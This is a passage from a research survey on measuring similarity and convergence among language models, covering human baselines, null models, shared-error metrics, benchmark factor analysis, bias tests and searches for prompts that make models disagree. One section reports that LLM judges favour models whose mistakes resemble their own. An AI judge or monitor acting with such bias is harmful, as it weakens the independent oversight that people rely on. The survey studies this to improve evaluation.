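| Divergent Association | List ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models did about as well as the people, except on Forward Flow, where the people scored somewhat higher. A benchmark that scored each answer separately would have missed the main difference between the groups.

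Models' answers are more alike than people's, but answer format explains some of this gap. Models gave longer answers than people to the first version of the Alternative Uses prompt, so Wenger and Kenett reworded it until the lengths were similar. When they kept only one-word uses, the distance was 0.708 between models' answers and 0.850 between people's, which halved the gap from 0.28 to 0.14. They conclude that models differ from people in substance. The remaining gap supports this, but its smaller size suggests that the main comparison may overstate the difference.

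Prompting narrowed the gap but did not close it. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised $200 for the top score, the distance between models on Alternative Uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576. Oddly, telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492.

### People and models in 13 languages

Davey and colleagues tested whether models also resemble one another outside English. They took 390 prompts in 13 languages, usually ones with at least three human answers, from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They then sampled 50 responses to each prompt from each of 23 open-weight models in five families, or 448,500 responses in total.

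The average cosine similarity was 0.750 between different models and 0.657 between different people. With the human figure as the null, the excess similarity is 0.093 out of a possible 0.343, or 0.27. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque, which was one of the three languages the models translated into worst.

A model can seem distinctive only because it performs badly. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than people were. The other eight all involved Gemma-3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, two very small models whose non-English text often broke down into nonsense. Researchers should filter out such failures before calling a model distinctive, using the precautions against biased filtering described earlier.

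Length is a more serious problem. The models' responses averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585. When Davey and colleagues cut every text to 500 characters and used a different encoder, the gap between same-model and human similarity fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. But this test compares mostly complete human answers with the openings of model responses. They also didn't repeat it for pairs of different models, so the 0.093 gap between models and people has no control for length.

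The human figure also bears on the hivemind dispute. People's answers to the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.657. Using the same encoder, Schaeffer and colleagues found a higher similarity, 0.70 to 0.72, between model responses that expressed different ideas. The prompts and lengths differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with models sharing a style that makes their responses similar even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their null could include such a style. If it does, correcting for the null removes some of the similarity that a study of convergence is trying to measure.

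### What readers highlight

In both of these studies, people wrote answers to a prompt. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, wanted a human baseline that did not come from an assigned task, so they used Glasp, a highlighting platform where readers mark passages of web pages for their own purposes. Their data cover 120 documents and 2,523 mark sets, each containing the sentences that one reader marked in one document.

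They had 18 models from 11 companies rank every sentence in each document by importance, and kept each model's top fifth. For each reader who had marked at least that many sentences, they randomly picked the same number from the ones that reader had marked. They then measured the overlap between each pair of sets.

Raw overlap is misleading here because two readers may both mark early or long sentences for unrelated reasons. To estimate how much overlap this causes, Nakayashiki and Watanabe repeatedly replaced the chosen sentences with random ones of similar length from a similar position in the document. Their measure of agreement is:

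excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences shared after replacement) ÷ sentences chosen

A typical document has 70 sentences, of which each reader or model chooses 14. Two readers share about 4.1 of their choices, but 3.5 of those are expected from position and length. The excess is 0.6 sentences, or about 0.04 of the 14 chosen. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share 8.7, of which 5.9 are expected. Their excess is 2.8 sentences, or about 0.20 of the 14, which is about five times the readers' figure.

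That pair is unusually similar. The median for all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, about 2.3 times the figure for readers. Ninety-nine pairs were clearly above the human level, and 28 were below the human average. Pairs of small models had a median of 0.041, almost the same as the figure for readers. So whether models agree more than people depends heavily on which models are in the panel.

The study also shows how a faulty null can produce a false finding. In an earlier version of the null, a replacement could pick the same sentence twice, which made some sets smaller and lowered the expected overlap. As a result, two pairs of simple sentence-selection algorithms appeared to agree more than readers did, which suggested that any two automatic procedures would. After the correction, all ten pairs of such algorithms scored within 0.011 of zero. Nakayashiki and Watanabe also checked that random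 selections scored close to zero, a test that any researcher using a null should run.

Even a sound null involves choices that affect the scores. Allowing replacements from a wider range of positions and lengths raised the readers' score from 0.040 to 0.064 and the score for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 from 0.203 to 0.317. The models' score remained about five times the readers', but the difference between the two scores grew by more than half.

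Agreement between repeated runs of the same model gives another reference point. GPT-5.4 had an excess agreement of 0.272 with a second run of itself, only moderately higher than its 0.203 with Claude Opus 5. GPT-4o's excess agreement with itself was 0.101. Two different models can therefore agree with each other more than another model agrees with itself, partly because some models are so inconsistent.

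### Why people are hard to match

Nakayashiki and Watanabe argue that a crowdworker who receives the model's instructions is in effect "running the model's prompt". If shared instructions make people's answers more alike, the human null will be too high and the models' similarity will look less unusual than it is.

Their own design has the opposite problem. Every model was ranking sentences by importance, while readers may have had different goals, such as finding a quotation or a recipe. To test how much a shared goal matters, they asked one model to predict what a reader would mark instead. Its agreement with its original choices fell to 39% of its usual self-agreement, compared with 91% when the instructions were only paraphrased. Part of the drop may come from the model doing the new task badly, but some of the gap between models and readers probably reflects the readers' different purposes.

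A study like this one compares models with people going about their lives, while a study with instructed participants compares how models and people do the same task. The second is a fairer test of whether models share dispositions, because the null should include whatever agreement the task itself creates.

Sampling is also difficult to match between models and people. A researcher can ask a model the same question 50 times in separate conversations, but a person remembers having answered it. Similarity among one model's answers therefore has no good human counterpart, and the closest comparison is between different models and different people. Davey and colleagues also compare one model with many people, reasoning that many users consult the same model but would otherwise hear from different people. This comparison makes sense for claims about the effect on users, but not for claims about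 whether rival models agree.

How researchers select answers can affect measured similarity as much as how many they collect. In the highlights study, the models ranked their sentences, so their sets contained their top choices, while the readers' sets were drawn at random from everything they had marked. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe drew the models' sentences at random too, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, and the gap between models and readers halved.

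The null also depends on which people are chosen. People from one country often agree for local reasons, as American students did when naming a country for the word norms used in the One-Word Census. Readers of one highlighting platform aren't representative either, and only 19.4% of the reader–document pairs had enough marks to enter the comparison. One of the two authors operates the platform, so a replication by someone else, on another site, would be valuable.

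People who answer without AI are also becoming hard to find. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human responses to three prompts in a pilot, but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. If researchers don't notice such answers, the "human" null will consist partly of model output, and the models will seem no more alike than people.

Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 people online and excluded 12 who finished suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. They compared the rest with people who had taken the same tests in person before language models were common. The online participants' answers were more varied on two of the tests and less varied on one, so there is no consistent sign that AI had narrowed people's answers.

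Older data have their own risk, because models may have trained on them. In an earlier paper on the highlights data, *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026), Nakayashiki and Watanabe warn that search engines crawl the pages where the platform displays popular highlights. Models may therefore have seen which sentences readers preferred, and this could raise the models' agreement with readers and with one another.

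In practice, researchers building a battery should collect new human answers to a subset of the open-ended items, preferably under supervision. Participants and models should get the same wording and length limit. Ten people per prompt would give 45 pairs of answers to compare, whereas three people would give only three pairs. Each person should answer a prompt once, and the researchers should compare those answers with one response from each of several unrelated models. The other nulls are much easier to obtain, since researchers can calculate them from responses already collected for the battery.

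## What do narrow capability benchmarks show that a broad battery does not?

On a capability benchmark, where every question has a correct answer, a researcher can calculate a good null from the models' accuracy. For open-ended answers, a good null requires human participants or a lot of labelling. Suppose that two models each get 90% of a set of four-option questions right, and that their errors are independent. Both will be right on 81% of the questions and wrong on 1%. If they choose among the three wrong options at random, they will match on a third of that 1%. Their accuracy alone will therefore lead them to give the same answer about 81.3% of the time.

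If the two models agree on 90% of the questions, their excess similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or 0.46. For two models with 50% accuracy, chance agreement is only 33.3%, so the same 90% agreement would give an excess similarity of 0.85. Once models are right more often than chance, raw agreement rises as their accuracy improves. A researcher who plotted raw agreement across releases would see what looked like convergence even if the models' errors stayed independent.

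### Three ways to compare errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced an early correction for accuracy in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image classifiers with people. Their measure, error consistency, has the same form as excess similarity but depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. The observed overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. The expected overlap is the share they would have if their errors were independent, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 for two models with 90% accuracy.

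Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that counts only matching options. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so that it can distinguish a slight preference from near-certainty:

observed agreement = average over questions of [p₁(A) × p₂(A) + p₁(B) × p₂(B) + …]

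expected agreement = c₁ × c₂ + (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂) × average of (1 ÷ number of wrong options)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here p₁(A) is the probability model 1 gives option A, and c₁ is the average probability it gives the correct option. If the probabilities are unavailable, the researcher assigns a probability of 1 to the option the model chose. The expected agreement for the two models above is then 81.3%, as before.

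Kim and colleagues use a simpler measure. Among the questions that both models get wrong, they count how often the wrong answers match. Two hypothetical models that each miss ten of 100 four-option questions can illustrate how the three measures differ.

| Overlap between the two sets of errors | Same answer | Error consistency | CAPA | Same wrong answer when both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ten questions, same wrong answers | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
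| Same ten questions, different wrong answers | 90% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0% |
| Five questions in common, same wrong answers | 90% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 100% |
| No questions in common | 80% | −0.11 | −0.07 | no such questions |

The two middle rows have the same CAPA for different reasons. In one, the models get the same questions wrong but never give the same wrong answer, while in the other they give five identical wrong answers. Researchers should therefore report the rate of matching wrong answers alongside CAPA.

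CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. If two identical models gave the correct option a 50% probability on every four-option question and split the rest evenly, their CAPA would be 0. Scores can therefore rise because models become more certain. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with alternative measures, so confidence probably doesn't explain all of their results.

### What similar errors do to judging and training

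Goel and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge favours models that make the same mistakes as it does. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, once with multiple-choice options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's similarity to nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

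Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were smaller but still significant, from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Using a judge from another developer therefore doesn't guarantee independent judgement.

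The bias may extend beyond language models used as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a different kind of automated judge, and found that the LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results don't show why. All the judges might read the marking criteria too literally, for example, or the human raters might follow unwritten conventions.

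Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% on average. The more similar the two models' errors were before training, the smaller the gain (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). The weaker models' answers apparently contained knowledge that the stronger models lacked.

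Finally, Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. This compares weaker with stronger models, so it isn't direct evidence of a trend over time, but it suggests that mistakes will become more similar if models keep improving.

### Do the models share mistakes, or are the questions misleading?

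Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

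A regression on Helm data suggests that accuracy matters more than a shared developer in how often two models give the same wrong answer. Two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would do so about 74% of the time, and coming from the same company adds only 2.2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company adds 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture adds 7.6.

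The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some wrong options tempting. If the three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of errors, two unrelated models will match 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time when both are wrong, so 60% agreement would be unremarkable. The increase in agreement with accuracy could also come partly from the questions, because good models may mostly miss the ones with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences in difficulty or in how close a wrong answer is to the right one. Goel and colleagues did test difficulty and found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, which counts against difficulty being the main cause.

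Later work uses stricter nulls. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples five answers per question from each model and compares the number of matching errors with the number expected from each question's most attractive wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) shuffles answers in a way that preserves each model's habits, such as favouring an option in a certain position. It still finds signs that models from different developers share confident errors, but the evidence comes from only 46 graduate-level science questions. On one of them, all four models answered D while the answer key lists B, so the key may be wrong.

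The habit of favouring one answer letter is common enough to matter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) flagged three models that gave a single letter in more than half of their replies. Like picking the second option on a values test, this habit can make models appear to converge. After adjustment for the models' skill and the questions' difficulty, the two most strongly correlated pairs out of 276 were a pair of Phi models and a pair of Llama models, as expected if models in the same family really do resemble each other.

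When a test has no multiple-choice options, models can't agree just because they choose the same tempting wrong answer or favour the same letter. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less affected by extreme values. Removing the 5.5% of questions with possible mistakes in the answer key changed the average error by only about 5%. This is the best evidence here that the models themselves share mistakes, though a question can also mislead without offering options. Combining 15 models therefore hardly reduced their shared bias, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of √15, or nearly four.

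Correlated errors are harder to interpret when the answer depends on chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models share the same outcome, so an unexpected one makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Without human forecasts on the same questions, these correlations can't show that the models reason in unusually similar ways.

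### What benchmarks do well

Capability benchmarks are easy to score, because a program can compare each answer with the key and no judge has to decide whether two essays agree. Every model answers the same questions under the same rules, which makes the results easier to compare across models and years. Repeating the measurement also takes little work. Kim and colleagues didn't have to run any models for their leaderboard analysis, since the leaderboards had already published the answers.

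Asking many questions on one subject can also uncover failings that a broad battery would probably miss. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172, which was enough to sort the errors by feature and by whether the models had said a script has a feature it lacks or lacks one it has. A broad battery with 50 of these questions would turn up about three of the shared errors, too few to reveal a pattern.

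*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer on 38 items of one language test, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper notes that some items being harder than others could also cause this, so the count can be used to find questions to investigate, but not to explain the errors.

### What the scores hide

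Two models with equal capability scores can behave very differently. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested 40 models and found a rank correlation of only −0.16 between capability and misalignment. Models with similar scores on knowledge tests had different safety scores. *PropensityBench* (2025) similarly found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a capability ranking based on users' votes. Some safety tests also make different models look the same. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, 11 of the 22 models tested with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) refused every request, so their scores were identical.

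Benchmarks also become less useful for studying errors as models improve. If two models each get 60% of 1,000 questions right and make independent errors, both will be wrong on about 160. At 98%, both will be wrong on fewer than one on average. Real models share more errors than this, but the few shared errors that remain at high accuracy are more likely to reflect faulty questions. The scores also move closer together. If one model improves from 60% to 96% and another from 80% to 98%, the gap falls from 20 points to 2, which shows only that both are near the maximum.

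Using many benchmarks helps less than their number suggests, because models that rank high on one tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Even for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, the median was 0.68.

Principal component analysis shows how few separate dimensions account for most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second, uncorrelated sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight, so a model that scored high on this component tended to do well on most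 of the benchmarks.

The second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tasks where a model acts as an agent, and negative weights to vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The post suggests that this pattern reflects Anthropic's priorities. If so, benchmark scores can reflect a developer's choices, but the effect is visible only after removing general capability.

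Other studies find an even stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that the general factor accounts for 75% of the variation. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component accounts for 79.4%. The number of factors isn't settled, though. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest study of this kind found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

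Part of the general factor is progress over time. Old models do badly on everything and new ones do well, so a sample that spans many years will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, that share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The fall might mean that developers are specialising, but the evidence is very weak because the later group contained only four models.

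A convergence study should use models' individual answers as well as their scores. Forty benchmarks may provide only one or two independent comparisons of scores, but the answers can still show which mistakes two models share.

### The cost of breadth

Narrow tests have a further advantage, which is that they need fewer items to rank models reliably. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates reliability (how well two separate measurements would correlate) from the number of items, n, and the average correlation between items, r:

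reliability = (n × r) ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A model that gets one question on a skill right tends to get others on that skill right too, so ten such questions might have an average correlation of 0.30. Their reliability would then be 3 ÷ 3.7, or 0.81. Ten questions on ten different behaviours might have an average correlation of only 0.05, and their reliability would be 0.5 ÷ 1.45, or 0.34. A researcher would need about 81 of these varied questions to match the reliability of the ten narrow ones.

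The same formula applies to similarity if one scores pairs of models instead of single models. The score on each item is then whether the two models agree, and r shows whether pairs that agree on one item tend to agree on others.

Near-duplicate items raise this figure without covering new situations. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They found that some items were related in ways that neither general ability nor the ability each benchmark tests could explain, which can be a sign of redundancy.

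A broad battery with enough items can have a reliable total that is still uninformative about individual behaviours. Suppose a battery covers eight behaviours with ten items each. Items on the same behaviour have a correlation of 0.30, and items on different behaviours have a correlation of 0.02. The average correlation across all 80 items is about 0.05, which gives the total a reliability of 0.81, the same as each behaviour's own score. However, the total's correlation with any one behaviour's score is only about 0.41, so it explains roughly 17% of the differences between models on that behaviour.

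A broad battery should therefore report a profile, with one score for each behaviour. In this example, the profile's eight scores use the same 80 items and are about as reliable as the total. They also preserve differences lost in the total, such as the gap between style and values in the earlier weighting example.

Some evidence suggests that behaviours are more closely related than in this example. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 37 behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation, and found that they form a general factor, much as capabilities do. If so, a total score would fairly summarise how well a model behaves. But a convergence study measures whether models behave in the same way, and two models can behave equally well while giving opposite advice on a dilemma with two defensible answers. Bosnjakovic's results also suggest caution, since developers ranked consistently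 on flaws but not on value leanings.

### One behaviour in depth

Not all narrow tests are about capability. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) gave 30 models from four families more than a million prompts about social stereotypes. They compared the models on six measures, including accuracy, the direction of any bias and how often a model declined to choose. This depth let them see that models can look alike for reasons that have little to do with being unbiased.

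The two main sets of questions were BBQ and UnQover. A typical BBQ item describes two people and asks which of them did something. The options are a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and "unknown", which is correct when the description doesn't contain enough information. UnQover also asks questions that the text can't answer, but offers only the two people as options.

On the ambiguous BBQ questions, instruction-tuned models often answered "unknown", so they looked neutral and similar. Differences reappeared on UnQover. GPT-4o mini, for example, often abstained on BBQ but tended to choose women on UnQover's gender questions. Jeong and colleagues conclude that abstention hides bias without removing it. They may be right, but the earlier objection to forced choices also applies here. It seems safer to treat the two tests as measuring different behaviours and to report both.

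Abstention can also distort the similarity measure. Suppose that, on 100 questions, one model gives 5 stereotypical answers, 1 anti-stereotypical answer and 94 answers of "unknown", while another gives 1 stereotypical answer, 5 anti-stereotypical answers and 94 of "unknown". The cosine similarity of these counts is 0.998. Without the "unknown" answers, it is 0.38, because the models lean in opposite directions when they answer. Jeong and colleagues observed this effect on BBQ, where heavy abstention made tuned models almost indistinguishable from their base versions by cosine distance.

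A model can abstain more often and still become more biased. Tuning made LLaMA 3.2 3B answer "unknown" much more often, yet its bias score on ambiguous questions rose from 11.95 to 15.71 (0 is neutral and 100 is fully stereotypical). The abstentions had mostly replaced anti-stereotypical answers, so a larger share of the remaining answers were stereotypical. With 50 items on bias, a broad battery could show that the model abstained more, but the shift in its remaining answers would be hard to detect.

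Averages over a deep test can also make models look more alike than they are. *IssueBench* (2025) measured which side models took when helping users write about 212 issues. It compared the models using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two models take each position equally often and 1 when their positions never overlap. The largest average divergence between any two models was 0.02, which the paper describes as extremely high similarity. But on a single issue, a divergence of 0.02 could mean that one model supports a position in 50% of its responses and the other in 66%, a difference some users would notice.

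### Do models that agree also reason alike?

Neither kind of test shows how a model reached its answer. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the internal representations of 16 open models from eight families as the models worked on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high if problems that have similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. Its maximum is 1.

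Average CKA was 0.897 on hard problems, which at most 4 of the 14 main models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least 10 solved. So the models were more alike internally on problems that most of them failed. Pairs of models that gave different answers also had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to use similar methods because there are few correct ones, but they haven't tested this explanation.

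They also split each model's layers (the successive stages of its computation) at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models represent problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

The first half of this conclusion needs a null baseline, because a high CKA can come from the networks' shared design rather than from anything the models learned. Untrained models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The second half is also uncertain. All the measurements come from the last token of the problem, before the model has written anything, so they don't capture written reasoning. The later layers also prepare the output, and models with different vocabularies may do this differently even if they have reasoned in the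 same way. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

The study is still good evidence that similar internals don't guarantee similar answers. Jeong and colleagues found the same within model families, where base and tuned versions had CKA scores above 0.94 on matching layers despite clear differences in behaviour. Claims about how models behave therefore have to be based on behavioural tests.

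It is harder to find out whether two models reached the same answer in the same way. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared each model's written reasoning in two languages and found that it could diverge even when the answers matched. Among 11,401 pairs of matching answers, 225 were wrong, and checking for agreement could not have caught them. A battery can make a similar comparison between models by asking for a reason with each value judgement and scoring the reasons separately. Even then, a model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer.

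### When to use each design

A narrow benchmark is better when a decision depends on whether models make the same mistakes. A hospital that wants a second model to check the first one's diagnoses needs to know how often both would make the same error, not whether they agree on style or politics. The questions should be hard enough that the models still miss many of them, and the researcher should keep every answer, not only the scores. For a single behaviour, such as bias in hiring, a deep test like that of Jeong and colleagues, run with and without the option to abstain, is more suitable.

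Any claim that models are becoming more alike in general requires a broad battery. Public benchmarks can supply thousands of prompts, and *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* drew on them for its 10,000-prompt map. But prompts written to test ability may leave little room for models to differ in values or conduct.

Most convergence studies would benefit from combining narrow benchmarks with a broad battery, by making the battery's factual part large enough to analyse errors. If two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, 200 questions provide 50 shared failures, and the rate at which their wrong answers match has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If they are both wrong on only 5%, the same precision takes 1,000 questions. The extra questions cost little because a program can score them. The combination also makes trends easier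 to interpret. If newer models share more factual errors but disagree about value trade-offs as much as before, they may be learning from more similar sources without adopting the same values.

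## How can prompts be chosen to make similar-looking models disagree?

Two models can follow different rules and still agree on every prompt in a battery, because the rules may happen to give the same answers to those prompts. For example, model A might advise doctors to break a patient's confidence only if someone is in danger, while model B advises it only if the patient reveals a crime.

| Cases | What the patient reveals | Model A | Model B |
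|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A plan to attack someone | report | report |
| 6 to 9 | An embarrassing but harmless and lawful habit | stay silent | stay silent |
| 10 | Shoplifting, years ago | stay silent | report |

The models agree on nine of the ten cases and disagree on the tenth. A test made up only of cases like the first nine would miss this difference, even if it had hundreds of them. To find it, a researcher needs disagreement-seeking prompts, which are written or searched for because they seem likely to make the models disagree.

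*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes how the same thing could happen with image classifiers. Owners tend to photograph pets with their phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A classifier could tell pets from wild animals by detecting traces of the camera, and on ordinary photographs its answers would match those of a classifier that used the animals themselves.

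### Searching for the largest difference

The method began in vision research. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compared models that predict what people perceive, such as how good an image looks. They had a computer generate test images to separate two models as clearly as possible, instead of choosing the images in advance.

One of Wang and Simoncelli's demonstrations uses two measures of image quality. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between a distorted image's pixels and the original's, while the structural similarity index compares patterns in the two images. The computer looks for the images with the highest and lowest structural similarity among those with the same mean squared error, then swaps the roles of the two measures. If people looking at a pair can easily see a difference between two images with the same mean squared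 error, that counts against mean squared error as a measure of quality.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes such a search. The program adds noise to an image, then changes it in many small steps. Each step moves the image in the direction that most increases its distance from the original on one measure, minus any part of that movement that would change the other measure.

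This approach is appealing because refuting a model takes far less work than confirming one. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) notes that nobody could test a model on every possible image, but in theory one counterexample is enough to show that it fails. The counterexample can also come from a large pool of existing images. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) searches such a pool for the unlabelled images on which image classifiers disagree most. With language models, searching a pool is easier than gradually modifying a prompt, because text can't be changed in the tiny steps that work on pixels.

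### Controversial images

Golan and colleagues extended the method to models that choose between categories. To find an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B reads as a 3, they used this score:

controversiality = the smallest of: A's probability for 7, 1 − A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and 1 − B's probability for 7

If A gives 0.90 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.10 to 7, the score is the smallest of 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, which is 0.80. Because the score is the smallest number, an image scores high only if both models are confident. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

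This search uses only the models' outputs, so it doesn't require correct answers. That makes it well suited to a behavioural battery, where many items have none. Two models can disagree about a moral dilemma without either being wrong, and the disagreement still shows that they differ. When an item does have a correct answer, conflicting outputs mean that at least one is wrong, and people can decide which after the search.

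In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Of the nine models, a generative one, meaning one that had learned what each digit looks like and not only how to tell digits apart, predicted their ratings best overall. On the ordinary digits alone, models trained only to tell digits apart did better. In a second experiment, which used small photographs, the best model overall was again not the best on ordinary images. Golan and colleagues ran this experiment twice, each time with new controversial images and 30 new people, and got nearly identical results.

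A ranking based on controversial items may therefore not hold for ordinary ones. Many of the images on which two models disagreed also looked like meaningless noise to people. Similarly, if two language models disagreed about a string of gibberish, that would reveal little about how they treat their users.

### Controversial sentences

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to text. It compared nine language models, ranging from a simple model based on counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each can estimate how probable a sentence is, so the researchers could check which of two eight-word sentences it gave the higher probability.

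In random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models mostly preferred the same sentence and predicted people's choices about equally well. The researchers then found controversial pairs in two ways. In the first, a program searched a collection of real sentences for pairs in which one model gave a high probability only to the first sentence and another only to the second.

The second way was to synthesise new sentences with a program that took a real sentence and replaced one word at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 29,157 words. Each replacement had to make the sentence as improbable as possible for one model while keeping it at least as probable as the original for the other. The program stopped after eight failed attempts in a row, then started again from the original with the roles reversed. "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" became "Nothing has a world of excitement and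 joys", which GPT-2 rated less probable than the original but a model called ELECTRA did not. With the roles reversed, the original became "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

The models were judged against 100 native English speakers, who chose which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. On the real pairs, GPT-2 and RoBERTa matched people's choices best, and the model based on two-word counts did worst. The synthetic pairs separated the models further, and the three weakest agreed with people far less than 50% of the time.

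Those scores don't measure how often the models match people on ordinary sentences. The two models targeted by a controversial pair rank its sentences in opposite order, so exactly one of them matches any given person's choice, and their accuracies on that pair must add up to 100%. A model can therefore score below 50% just because it was compared with models that match people better. Even the two-word counts predicted people's choices quite well when the pairs were random.

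The search also tends to select cases on which people disagree. At least nine out of ten participants chose the same sentence in 52.2% of the random pairs, but in 36.6% of the controversial pairs of real sentences. A language-model battery may also select prompts on which people disagree, so a researcher should ask people to answer the disputed prompts before calling either model's answer odd.

Looking for disagreement also can't uncover a mistake that all the models share. Golan and colleagues suggest adding other procedures to look for shared failures. The factual questions from the previous section can reveal some of them.

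Psychologists have used a similar approach to compare theories. *Toward ‘Computational-Rationality’ Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* simulated four models of how confident people feel about what they see, then tested people only under the conditions where the models' predictions diverged most. This revealed differences between two models that researchers had thought explained the behaviour equally well.

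### 300,000 conflicts between values

Commercial language models usually return text but not the probability of a given sentence, so researchers need another way to find divisive prompts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write requests in which two values conflict. They wanted to find flaws in developers' behaviour specifications, but their study also serves as a very large search for prompts that make models disagree.

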